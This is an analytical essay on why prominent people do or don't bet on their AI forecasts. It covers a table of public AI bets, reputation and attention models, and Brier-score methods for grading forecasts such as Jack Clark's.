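The editors found real disagreements surprisingly hard to identify. Scientists learn to test hypotheses, but not to find colleagues who expect a different result. Each bet took months to write, and the process often changed what the two sides disagreed about. A reader of Sumner's Econlib post had the same experience with friends. When they tried to specify a bet precisely, they often found that they had been arguing about different things. The same may have been true of DeBoer and Alexander's disagreement over 2029.

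Eric Horvitz, a prominent AI researcher at Microsoft, supplied ten predictions for the first column and was willing to have them tested. The editors offered them as bets, but no one challenged him. The argument from reputation implies that lesser-known researchers should have been eager to bet against him, because a young researcher who won would have gained attention and one who lost would have suffered little.

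Perhaps Horvitz's predictions were so sensible that few people disagreed, or few people read the column. A junior researcher might also have hesitated to contradict a powerful colleague in print. That would be a concern about reputation, but on the part of the challenger, who supposedly has nothing to lose. An anonymous survey could have distinguished these explanations. If many researchers had privately given the predictions low probabilities and still hadn't challenged him, agreement could not explain their silence.

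Caplan also found few takers for a bet on human extinction. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says that although Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples", no one else tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted $250 in 2026.

Most of those followers aren't famous, so they can't all have been protecting a prominent reputation. The terms of the bet may explain why they didn't accept. Caplan's payment is in effect a loan, and repaying double in under four years means paying interest of at least 19% a year above inflation. Someone who expected the world to end could probably borrow at a lower rate elsewhere.

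### When even a sure win isn't worth the trouble

Scott Sumner, an economist and blogger, explained in detail on Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet. He objected to the assumption that anyone who refuses must be afraid of losing. He is near the end of his career, cares little about small sums and wants to avoid aggravation. He would feel bad if he lost, and he would feel bad for a friend if he won $50 from them.

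Sumner's best example involves Musk, who had posted a comment that Sumner took to mean that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried would escape arrest because of his political donations. Sumner was sure this was wrong, but he thought that accepting a bet from Musk and winning it would have been "a nightmare", because hostile readers would then have bombarded him with challenges. Some of their bets would have been too vague to settle. They would have taunted him for refusing, and he would have worried about whether they would pay if he accepted.

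We can add this to the break-even formula. Let C be the cost of arranging a bet and dealing with its aftermath, in dollars, which the bettor bears whether they win or lose. The bet is then worth accepting only if

p × (S + G) − (1 − p) × (S + L) > C.

A bet isn't worth taking, even for someone certain to win, if the time and trouble it takes outweigh the stake plus any gain in prestige. An hour or two of irritation would be enough to put off Sumner, who had $50 at stake and no interest in winning prestige. A researcher facing 50 hours of drafting might not find a minor publication and a little credit worth the work.

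We can separate aggravation from fear for a reputation by looking at how someone responds to a bet they are almost sure to win. Someone who fears a public loss should accept it if winning brings them something, while someone avoiding aggravation should refuse it as firmly as any other bet. Sumner says he might accept a large bet if it were so favourable that his wife insisted, which still fits aggravation, since a large enough prize would make up for the trouble.

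Kelly offered to host the bet Marcus proposed to Musk in 2022, which would have reduced the paperwork, but Musk still didn't respond. A host couldn't have stopped other people from challenging Musk too, though, and that might have been the larger nuisance for someone with his audience.

Readers do challenge well-known forecasters to bet. In 2026 a reader on Astral Codex Ten told Alexander to message him to agree on a bet. The reader was willing to bet on 2027, 2029 or 2030, but thought a distant year would be impractical. Another reader, commenting on deBoer's offer, mentioned having bet against the AI Futures team, the group behind AI 2027, "back when they were accepting them". The team may have stopped because it received too many requests, but the reader gave no reason.

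Sumner also worried about collecting his winnings, but thought Musk might pay because someone so famous would be under pressure to do so. Harris's story about the tequila bet gives some reason to doubt this, although that bet was private and Musk faced no such pressure until Harris wrote about it years later.

Dourado argued that a refusal to bet is informative because the expected winnings should often outweigh the drawbacks. Sumner replied, in effect, that people often pass up small gains. Few hotel guests rebook their room whenever the price drops, even though it would save them money, and nobody infers that they doubt the new price.

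Sumner also thinks that big swings in markets and inflation are mostly unpredictable, and that economists who compete to predict them are like statisticians boasting about their skill at roulette. He would prefer people to judge his policy advice. This is a good reason for him not to bet on inflation, but it doesn't excuse someone who has already announced a date for AGI from betting on it.

### Cowen's "tax upon ideas"

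Cowen objects that commentators might say less in public debate if they were expected to back whatever they said with money. Caplan, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax*, first replied that the norm would tax false ideas. He then conceded that it would also tax thinking out loud, but finally narrowed this to thinking out loud and then refusing to back down after constructive criticism.

In Caplan's last version, a forecaster can avoid the tax by softening the claim. Alexander did roughly this when he explained that his median was in the early 2030s. Musk could have done it in 2024 by saying he had only been guessing. He had introduced the forecast with the words "My guess", but the headline above Morris's report presented it as a plain prediction. Cowen's worry is partly justified here. An executive who has to bet a million dollars on every guess made in an interview may stop guessing, and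 listeners would lose whatever value the guesses had.

If challenges work like a tax on forecasting, people who receive them should make fewer or more careful forecasts afterwards. Someone who only fears losing a bet can ignore the challenges and keep forecasting as before. Musk kept making bold claims about AI after both of Marcus's letters, which fits the second pattern. Alexander published exact probabilities four months after deBoer's offer, although he says he did so because someone had misinterpreted his views. But we can't see the forecasts that other people withheld because they expected a challenge, and those are the ones that concern Cowen.

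### Hostility, greed and employers

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why offers to bet win so little respect when most intellectuals understand that they show confidence. He suggests that these offers also send unflattering signals. A bettor may seem confrontational, greedy, too invested in a topic that others are discussing for fun, impulsive with money, or willing to use wealth to win an argument. He thinks giving the winnings to charity may not help much, because the bet still brings money into a conversation that people like to regard as selfless.

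Readers who commented on deBoer's post differed widely in their views on betting. One called the view that opinions count only if you bet on them "pathetic". Another thought that the custom made sense among traders, who bet all day, but that nobody should impose it on normal people. Others said a bet made an opinion much more interesting because it forced both sides to write down what they expected.

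The psychologist Steven Pinker's reply to a different kind of challenge supports Hanson. In 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI, and podcasters and debating societies quickly offered to host it. Alexander reports in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker declined because he thought debates were confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. A debate involves no money and no forecast that could fail, so Pinker's objection was to the confrontation, at least by his own account. He set out his arguments about AI in an open letter and invited Alexander to respond, which suggests that he wasn't avoiding the subject. However, people can lose standing in a debate too.

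Hanson's explanation fits AI Magazine's column less well, because the bets there involved no money and the researchers said they liked the idea, though some may just have been polite. It also fits Alexander poorly, because he writes for an audience that tends to admire betting. Comparing audiences with different attitudes to betting would be a useful test. People who refuse bets because bets look bad should accept more of them where betting is normal, while people who refuse because they fear losing should be more reluctant in front of an audience that carefully tracks who was right.

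Employers might also discourage bets. An AI company could reasonably object to staff betting on what AI will do next year, since they may know about unreleased systems and a lost bet could embarrass the company. But Musk runs his own companies, and Alexander and deBoer write for themselves, so this concern probably doesn't apply to them. Two of the three editors of the betting column worked at Google, so Google at least didn't stop them from promoting bets.

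We could separate the effect of employers' rules from that of reputation by checking whether people start betting when they leave a company, because the rules stop applying but their public reputation changes little. Brundage signed his bet with Marcus about two months after leaving OpenAI. That timing is consistent with his job having held him back, but he may just have had more free time, and we can't tell which from one departure.

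## Who does bet on AI, and are they lesser-known or contrarian?

If well-known forecasters avoid bets to protect their reputations, the people who do bet on AI should mostly be obscure, contrarian or both. At least twenty bets on AI are public. The largest dates from August 2026, and one of the bettors is a well-known philosopher.

### A $300,000 bet on economic growth

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet in a post on X on 14 August 2026. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, suggested terms the same day. Five people soon agreed on the version in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession won't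 count. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

The agreement consists of three bets at odds of 4:1. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho, who could lose $200,000 in total. To break even on average, those who bet on fast growth need a 20% chance of winning, while Moll and Ho need an 80% chance. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok recalled his own quip that a bet is "a tax on bullshit", but he thought both sides meant what they said. He agreed with Moll.

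Nobody holds the money in the meantime. Under its terms, the bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so Albanie has to trust Ho to pay him $100,000 up to seven years from now. A well-known person would lose more standing by failing to pay, which makes other people more willing to bet with them. This works against the argument from reputation, although having an audience may also make someone reluctant to bet.

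### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect their winnings if they are right. *Betting on bad futures* explains that in 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested paying the pessimist in advance. Caplan used this method in his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) wrote that his own perfect betting record had "genuinely impressed" Yudkowsky, so in this case a reputation helped bring about a bet.

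Yudkowsky received $100 and must repay double after 13 years, an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could have borrowed at a lower rate elsewhere, the bet makes more sense as a public statement of his view than as a loan.

Greg Colbourn, whose name Caplan spells "Colburn", seems to have had the same motive when he took similar terms in 2026. He had already bet a member of the Effective Altruism Forum €10,000 that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. In a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, he said that a bet would have more "signalling value" against someone outside effective altruism. He had also offered to bet up to $250,000, because he thought a small bet would have less impact. The only loans he could get were secured on cryptocurrency and cost about 10% a year. That is far cheaper than Caplan's terms, which amount to at least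 19% above inflation, so he can't have accepted them for the money.

Bets on very fast growth have a milder version of the same problem. If everyone becomes rich, a few thousand dollars will hardly matter to the winner. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan says he and Barnett set their stakes in S&P 500 shares for this reason. People who expect AI to transform the world soon therefore have less reason than their opponents to bet for money, regardless of how a loss might affect their reputations.

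### Twenty bets and the people who made them

Most of the other bettors are researchers, economists or writers. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus. Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon are economists who disagree about whether new technology will revive productivity growth. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded the AI company Mechanize, Jan Kulveit is an AI safety researcher, and Diego Basch is a software entrepreneur. Michael Vassar once ran the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger answered an offer to bet that Barnett and Besiroglu posted on LessWrong in 2022.

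For each bet in the table, the side named first thinks the event will happen. "Widely" means someone's views already reached a large general audience, and "in the field" means their views were known mainly to people who follow AI or economics. These ratings are rough.

| Bet | How well known when betting | Contrarian side | Stakes (same order) | End date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
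| Kurzweil v. Kapor: a computer passes a strict Turing test | Both widely | Kurzweil | $10,000 each, for charity | End of 2029 | Open |
| Brynjolfsson v. Gordon: US productivity growth averages over 1.8% a year in the 2020s | Both widely | Brynjolfsson, mildly | A few hundred dollars, for charity | End of 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky v. Caplan: AI ends the world | Both widely | Yudkowsky | $100 in advance, $200 back | Start of 2030 | Open |
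| Yudkowsky v. Christiano: AI wins olympiad gold | Yudkowsky widely, Christiano in the field | Neither clearly | Credit only | 2025 | Yudkowsky won |
| Brundage v. Marcus: AI does eight of ten tasks | Marcus widely, Brundage in the field | Brundage | $20,000 v. $2,000, for charity | End of 2027 | Open |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan: world output quadruples or halves | Caplan widely, Karnofsky in the field | Karnofsky | $1,000 v. $5,000 | End of 2044 | Open |
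| Barnett v. Caplan: AI gets A's on Caplan's exams | Caplan widely, Barnett in the field | Neither clearly | $500 each | January 2029 | Caplan expects to lose |
| Barnett v. Caplan: world output grows by over 30% in a year | Caplan widely, Barnett in the field | Barnett | $500 v. $2,000, in shares | Start of 2043 | Open |
| Colbourn v. Caplan: AI ends the world | Caplan widely, Colbourn little | Colbourn | $250 in advance, $500 back | Start of 2030 | Open |
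| MacAskill v. Moll: US output per person grows by 15% in a year | MacAskill widely, Moll in the field | MacAskill | $10,000 v. $40,000 | End of 2033 | Open |
| AI Futures team v. Basch: AI becomes a superhuman coder | Team widely, Basch little | AI Futures team | $100 each | End of 2028 | Open |
| AI Futures team v. Kulveit: *AI 2027* proves at least as accurate as an older forecast | Team widely, Kulveit in the field | Neither clearly | $100 v. $800 | April 2028 | Open |
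| Alexander v. a commenter: AI images follow complicated instructions | Alexander widely, commenter little | Neither clearly | $100 | June 2025 | Alexander won |
| Besiroglu v. Litt: AI writes top-quality mathematics papers | Both in the field | Besiroglu | 3:1, with Litt risking more | March 2030 | Litt expects to lose |
| Albanie and Cohen v. Ho: as for MacAskill and Moll | Albanie in the field, others little | Albanie and Cohen | $50,000 v. $200,000 | End of 2033 | Open |
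| Tomás B. and Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu: AI reaches two of seven milestones | Barnett and Besiroglu in the field, others little | Neither clearly | $2,000 v. $1,000 | Start of 2026 and of 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| A LessWrong user v. Vassar: AI wins olympiad gold | Vassar in the field, user little | Neither clearly | $500 | 2026 | AI reached gold standard in 2025 |
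| Colbourn v. a forum user: AI kills everyone | Both little | Colbourn | €10,000 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Remmelt v. Abramovitch: AI companies' revenues collapse | Both little | Remmelt | $5,000 v. $25,000 | End of 2026 | Remmelt expects to lose |
| Two forum users: US unemployment averages over 8% in 2027 | Both little | The one who says yes | $1,000 v. $2,000 | End of 2027 | Open |

AI Magazine's three bets are missing from the table because the column's editors recruited the bettors.

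### Do famous people bet?

Thirteen of the 20 bets involve at least one widely known person, but five of those 13 involve Caplan, who has argued for years that scholars should bet. Barnett and Besiroglu also appear repeatedly. They bet against rapid progress in 2022, and each later bet on it. A few people who like betting make up much of the list, and they may be as unrepresentative as any group of contrarians.

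The famous bettors seem to choose their opponents carefully. In ten of the 13 bets, the opponent was also well known, at least in the field. The exceptions are Caplan's bet with Colbourn, Alexander's with a commenter, and the AI Futures team's with Basch, and nobody could lose more than about $250 in any of those. The pattern of opponents fits Caplan's remark that he prefers to bet against famous people. Another possible explanation is that people in the same field know each other and expect to get paid.

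AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* offered $100 to anyone who found an error in it and invited anyone who disagreed with a forecast to propose a bet. AI Futures Project later reported that many people had proposed bets, but that it had confirmed only two. In one of them, Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than a forecast its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published years before. Kulveit risked $800 to win $100, so he needed to be about 89% sure of winning to expect to break even.

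The team was already becoming reluctant to take more bets. Most offers came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion (a rapid improvement in AI driven by AI itself) in 2027 or 2028, and the team thought betting on this repeatedly would be boring. It would also be risky, since ten $100 bets on the same question amount to one $1,000 bet. So a prominent forecaster might turn down most challengers without fearing a loss to any one of them. The team said it would rather bet on what would happen if an explosion occurred.

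Of the widely known people in the table, Kurzweil, Kapor and MacAskill risked the most, at $10,000 each. Kurzweil and Kapor's money goes to charity whoever wins. MacAskill's winnings would also go to charity, but he has to pay Moll in cash if he loses. Ho, Moll, Albanie, Cohen, Abramovitch and Brundage are less famous, and each risked more than $10,000.

The famous people who bet on AI mostly bet small sums, which is the reverse of what we would expect from people protecting a reputation. In the break-even formula, a famous forecaster needs less confidence to accept a large bet than a small one, because the money makes up for the reputation at risk. Reputation should therefore matter most in small bets. Either these bettors don't expect a loss to hurt them much, or they like to be seen betting. Famous people who do fear a loss may not bet at all, so they would be missing from a list of bets.

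### Are the bettors contrarians?

Fourteen of the 20 bets have a clear contrarian on one side. This is weaker evidence for the selection effect than it seems, because people only bet when they disagree, so contrarians would be overrepresented even if nobody cared about reputation. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 experts hold an unpopular view, and each of them bets against a different expert who holds the popular one. Half of the 200 bettors are then contrarians, although only a tenth of the experts are.

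We can test whether reputation matters by checking which side the more famous bettor takes. Six bets have a clear contrarian and pair a widely known bettor with a less famous one. The famous side defends the common view in four and is the contrarian in two (MacAskill's bet and the AI Futures team's bet with Basch). But three of those four are Caplan's. Excluding his bets leaves only one where the famous side defends the common view and two where it is the contrarian, which is far too few to draw any conclusion from.

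In the other six bets it's hard to say who was contrarian. Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave olympiad gold a low probability, and Yudkowsky won because his was higher. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, though the olympiad certified only Google's result. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also been somewhat unclear about the deadline. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had at first given less than 4% for the end of 2025, then raised his figure to 8% after looking at problems and medal cutoffs. He hoped they would settle the bet on whether an AI built before the 2025 contest could win gold.

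A contrarian view can also become a common one before the bet ends. In March 2025 Besiroglu bet Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by March 2030 AI would write papers in number theory as good as those in the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal. Under the terms in Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), the AI must work without detailed guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt decides who has won. Litt gave 3:1 odds, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning. Less than a year later, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted him as saying "I now expect to lose this bet."

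### Do contrarians have more to lose?

A commenter on Overcoming Bias made almost the opposite prediction, that contrarians should be the most reluctant to bet. Someone who disputes the common view and loses looks as though they were confident in a silly idea, while someone who defends it loses little status because everyone else was wrong too. The commenter worried that a custom of betting would therefore help defenders of the status quo to suppress new ideas.

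This seems to conflict with the earlier result that an audience should penalise a surprising loss more than an expected one. The two can be reconciled if good forecasters rarely raise false alarms but often miss real upsets. Suppose that an audience is 50% sure that a forecaster is good. When an upset is coming, good forecasters predict it 40% of the time and ordinary ones 20%. When nothing unusual is coming, good forecasters still predict an upset 2% of the time and ordinary ones 20%. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the audience's estimate after the result should be:

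| Side taken | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Common view | 55% | 43% |
| Contrarian view | 67% | 9% |

Losing costs the defender of the common view about 7 percentage points and the contrarian about 41, as the commenter predicted.

But most of the contrarian's loss of reputation happens before anyone knows the result. If the audience thinks an upset has a 10% chance, its estimate of the forecaster should drop from 50% to 22% as soon as they predict one. For someone already known for the unpopular view, that drop has already happened. By betting, they risk another 13 points and could gain 44. So the fear of looking silly should deter people who have kept an unpopular view to themselves much more than people who have published it. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the AI Futures team were all known for their views before they bet on them.

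Many contrarians also get generous odds. Remmelt and Karnofsky got 5:1, and Barnett and MacAskill got 4:1 on fast growth. According to Caplan, Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period. But at 5:1 he needs only a 17% chance of winning to break even, so he could lose without having misjudged anything.

Remmelt now puts his chance of winning at one in eight. At that probability he should expect to lose $1,250 on average, as he acknowledged in the comments on his post with Marcus Abramovitch, where he also said he would keep to the bet. The companies' revenues have since risen far above the limits in the bet. Remmelt had wanted to bet on a fall in investment in AI companies, but accepted revenue as a compromise in return for the high odds, so if he loses, he can fairly say that the bet didn't test exactly what he believed.

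Barnett's 2022 bets show even more clearly that people don't always expect to win the bets they make. He and Besiroglu bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones, which include high scores on tests of mathematics and coding, olympiad gold, and a robot that can empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Tomás B. took the bet for the start of 2026 at even odds. For 2030, Helm-Burger put $1,500 against their $500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Barnett wrote at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet.

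Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, years before they were due. He said his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully enough about the milestones. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett was surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against them, since anyone who knew the tests could have seen that the predictions were poor. Most potential takers had little fame to protect, so this looks like another case of people not bothering to bet even on good terms.

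Readers often misunderstand odds, which gives famous bettors a reason to worry. After publishing their bet, Marcus and Brundage added a warning to the terms not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Marcus had staked a tenth as much as Brundage, and a reader might have thought he had doubts. He therefore had to worry about how the terms looked as well as about losing. His earlier offers to Musk are better evidence of what he thinks, since he was prepared to risk far more on similar claims.

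### Caplan bets on the status quo

Caplan's success is some evidence that defending the common view is a comfortable way to bet. In a 2021 Econlib post, he expected his record to reach 22 wins out of 22 within two weeks. One commenter, who had worked at a hedge fund, said Caplan essentially bets on the status quo and finds people who will give him even odds. The commenter called this a good bet but compared it to investments that make small, steady gains until a single loss wipes them out. Another commenter said Caplan's "one simple trick" was to bet against extreme events and predictions of doom.

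How impressive the record is depends a lot on the trick. Someone with a 50% chance of winning each bet would have only one chance in eight million of winning 23 in a row, while someone who picks bets with a 95% chance of winning would have a 31% chance. The second person doesn't need to be better than others at predicting the future, but they do need a supply of opponents who will accept even odds on something with a 5% chance. As another commenter pointed out, Caplan's bets at least show how overconfident individuals are.

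In all five of his bets in the table, Caplan bets against dramatic change. This has gone badly for the bet on his exams, which AI could pass with an A within months. He may still do well on the others, which are about the world economy and human survival, because those change much more slowly than test scores.

The commenter who described the trick also had an explanation for why other pundits don't copy Caplan. Most of them gain status from predictions that sound bold but contain enough qualifications to avoid being proved wrong. An opponent in a bet won't accept the qualifications, so the pundit has to defend the dramatic claim against someone who can say that nothing much will happen. The commenter concluded that betting is a "no-win prospect" for big thinkers like Cowen. Another reader thought this was unfair to Cowen, but it would explain why the people on the list who forecast enormous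 changes mostly get long odds, while Caplan can give them.

### Why nobody can calculate how often famous people refuse

To find out whether famous people refuse more bets than others, we would need to know how many offers each group receives. The widely known people in the table accepted 13 bets, which would be half of their offers if they received 26 but one in 200 if they received 2,600. People make most offers in private messages or replies on social media, and hardly anyone publishes a list of the ones they turned down. We know about Musk's silence, for example, because Marcus wrote about it.

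Offers would be hard to count even if everyone cooperated. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* said that Colbourn had kept a similar offer open for about a year. Thousands of people might have seen it, but it isn't clear that someone who read it and moved on has refused a bet. It can also be unclear whether someone has accepted one. One LessWrong reader believed for months that he had taken up Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, until Barnett told him they had never confirmed the bet.

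The list of accepted bets is also incomplete, and the missing bets are probably not a random sample. A bet attracts attention when someone famous makes it. Two colleagues who bet $50 on next year's AI models leave no public trace, and the unemployment bet in the table is easy to find only because the two people arranged it in the comments under Remmelt's. Famous people appear in 13 of the 20 bets, which surely overstates their share of all bets. They could be much more reluctant to bet than everyone else and still appear in most of the bets listed.

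### What can we infer from a bet made for publicity?

Some people gain attention from a bet even if they lose. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* suggests staking reputation on a prediction and compares this to a cheap call option, which is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. The buyer makes a large profit if the price soars and otherwise loses only what the option cost. Similarly, a little-known person who publicly bets on a startling claim risks little reputation for the chance to gain a lot.

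Acceptance can still tell us something if the stake is large enough. Let a be the bettor's own stake, b the other side's stake, and A the value to them of the attention, which they get whether they win or lose. Ignoring other effects on their reputation, the bet is worth accepting when

p × b − (1 − p) × a + A > 0, which means p > (a − A) / (a + b).

If the attention is worth as much as the stake, the bet is worth taking at any chance of winning, so accepting it reveals nothing about the bettor's beliefs. That could easily be true of Basch, who risked $100 against the team behind a scenario that almost a million people had visited online. If attention were worth $2,000 to Remmelt, he would have needed to put the chance of a crash at 10%, instead of 17%, for the bet to be worth making.

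Attention makes much less difference to Ho. If the attention were worth $5,000 to him, he would still need to be 78% sure that explosive growth won't happen by the end of 2033, compared with 80% if it were worth nothing. Unless he is so rich that $200,000 is trivial to him, his bet is better evidence of sincere belief than anything a famous person has staked on AI. Hardly anyone had heard of his views on the subject before he made the bet.

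## Do the probabilities that well-known figures state go untested?

Well-known people have bet little money on their AI forecasts, but others can score a forecast without a bet. How many can be scored depends largely on how the forecasts are worded.

### Four kinds of forecast

A forecast about AI may be dated and checkable, undated, vague, or unpayable (nobody could collect on a bet if it came true). One person can make several of these kinds of forecast within a few months.

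In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that there was a "60%+" chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). Later in the essay he wrote "~60%", and said he would give 30% for 2027 if pushed. He didn't expect it in 2026, so this amounts to about 30% by the end of 2027.

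Even so, it isn't entirely clear what he was forecasting. He gave "60%+" as the probability of a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and "~60%" as the probability of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". A model might count as training a successor if it reran its own training recipe with more computing power, without doing any research.

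A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described much the same event without a date. Its timeline puts the stage at which AI builds and trains new models in "20XX?". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as arguing in the post that AI could become capable of this "in the near future". Although an undated forecast can come true, it can never fail, because its supporters can always say it needs more time.

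People sometimes try to grade undated forecasts anyway. AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks predictions by well-known AI forecasters, lists a forecast that AI will raise researchers' productivity by 50 to 200% before full AGI arrives. The site's AI-assisted assessment cites a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. This is early evidence against the forecast, but it can't refute it, because the gains could still come at any time before AGI.

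Anthropic's post also contains a vague forecast, that self-improving AI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This would be hard to check even with a date, because nobody has defined how prepared an institution has to be. According to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, he told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026 that the singularity had already arrived. The word refers to a point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee the results, but there is no agreed test for it. Clark had given exact figures five months earlier, so he doesn't avoid numbers in general. He may just choose his words differently for a lecture than for readers who follow AI closely.

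Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that collects and grades people's forecasts, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying in 2025 that "the real AI" was about five years away. He thought it would lead to human extinction, "probably within a few years of its development", so a bet on that outcome could not be paid if he won.

Paying the pessimist in advance, as Caplan did with Yudkowsky, solves the problem of collecting on a bet about extinction. Scoring forecasts has a similar problem that payment can't fix, because anyone alive to work out the score will find that extinction hasn't happened. A forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will score 0.2² = 0.04, but would have scored a perfect zero by calling it impossible. Scoring therefore rewards forecasters for understating the risk, whatever they believe. But forecasts of extinction usually depend on earlier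 steps, such as AI taking over AI research, and people can score forecasts of those steps.

### What one outcome can show

On the Brier scale, where lower scores are better, Clark's 60% forecast will score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens by the end of 2028 and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who had no idea and said 50% would score 0.25 either way. The table also includes his 30% forecast for 2027.

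| When the event happens | Score for the 30% forecast | Score for the 60% forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Clark would do best if it happened in 2028, although his own figures make "later or never" more likely (40%, against 30% for 2028).

Brier scores also discourage exaggeration, at least among people who care about their score. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, but publicly gives it probability r, should expect an average score of

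p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The part that depends on r is smallest, at zero, when they say what they believe. If Clark believes 60% and says so, he should expect to score 0.24, but if he says 90% to get attention, he should expect 0.33.

If AI research still needs humans at the end of 2028, critics who say Clark was wrong will commit Gardner's "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy", since Clark gave that outcome a 40% chance. One of the forecasts in Taylor's collection has already been judged this way. Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that during 2025 one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. None did, and Taylor marked the forecast "False". A score of 0.36 would have been fairer, since McLau had allowed for failure.

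A single outcome can still change how much we trust one forecaster compared with another. Suppose a sceptic gives Clark's event only a 10% chance, and a reader trusts the two of them equally. If the event happens, the reader should raise the chance that Clark's view was the better one from 50% to 86%, because Clark gave the event six times the sceptic's probability. If it doesn't happen, that chance should fall to 31%.

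We need many forecasts to check whether the events someone gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives ten separate events a 60% chance each and only four happen. A calibrated forecaster (one whose probabilities match how often things happen) would do that badly or worse about 17% of the time, so it could easily be bad luck. If only 40 out of 100 happened, the chance of a calibrated forecaster doing that badly or worse would be less than one in 10,000, so luck would be a very poor explanation.

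These numbers hold only if the events are independent, and the events in one person's AI forecasts rarely are. Someone who expects fast progress will forecast high test scores, high revenues and early automation, and may be right or wrong about all of them together. A hundred such forecasts might provide no more evidence of the person's accuracy than a handful of unrelated ones.

Short-term forecasts also test only part of what someone believes about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI can expect high scores and still think it is far away. They could forecast every score correctly and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive.

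A group's forecasts can sometimes expose overconfidence before anyone knows the result. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Many readers must therefore have been too confident, though we can't yet tell which.

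### Turning a pundit's phrase into a number

Of the 12 forecasts about 2025 that Taylor graded, only McLau's included a probability. In 2015, Tetlock proposed a way to score forecasts that lack one, without the forecasters' help.

In *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, Tetlock planned to have politically balanced panels read pundits' articles and estimate what probability each writer had in mind. His team would publish the estimates and invite the pundits to correct them. Superforecasters, the best volunteers from his tournament, would forecast the same events so that everyone could see who did better.

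His main example was an article in which Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote that the risks "tilt heavily" towards inflation below official targets. The readers thought this meant anything from 70 to 99%, and the team used the middle of the range, 85%. The superforecasters gave the same outcome a 72% chance. If inflation stayed below target, Summers would score 0.02 and the superforecasters 0.08. If it didn't, he would score 0.72 and they 0.52.

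But 72% is inside the range that readers gave Summers, so he may have agreed with the superforecasters exactly. The difference in their scores would then come entirely from the readers' guess. Other phrases are even vaguer. Tetlock found that "distinct possibility" could mean anything from 20 to 80%, and the midpoint of that range, 50%, scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The plan avoids the main obstacle to bets and tournaments, because a pundit who ignores it still gets a score. A pundit who thought the readers had exaggerated his confidence could correct them by stating a probability. If he said nothing, he could still complain later that they had misread him, but he would have to explain why he hadn't corrected them at the time.

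The team also translated articles by Paul Krugman, Thomas Friedman and Peggy Noonan. Tetlock warned that a proper comparison would need many judgements over a long period, and he asked foundations and news organisations to help. It isn't clear whether the project went any further.

### Dario Amodei's forecast about code

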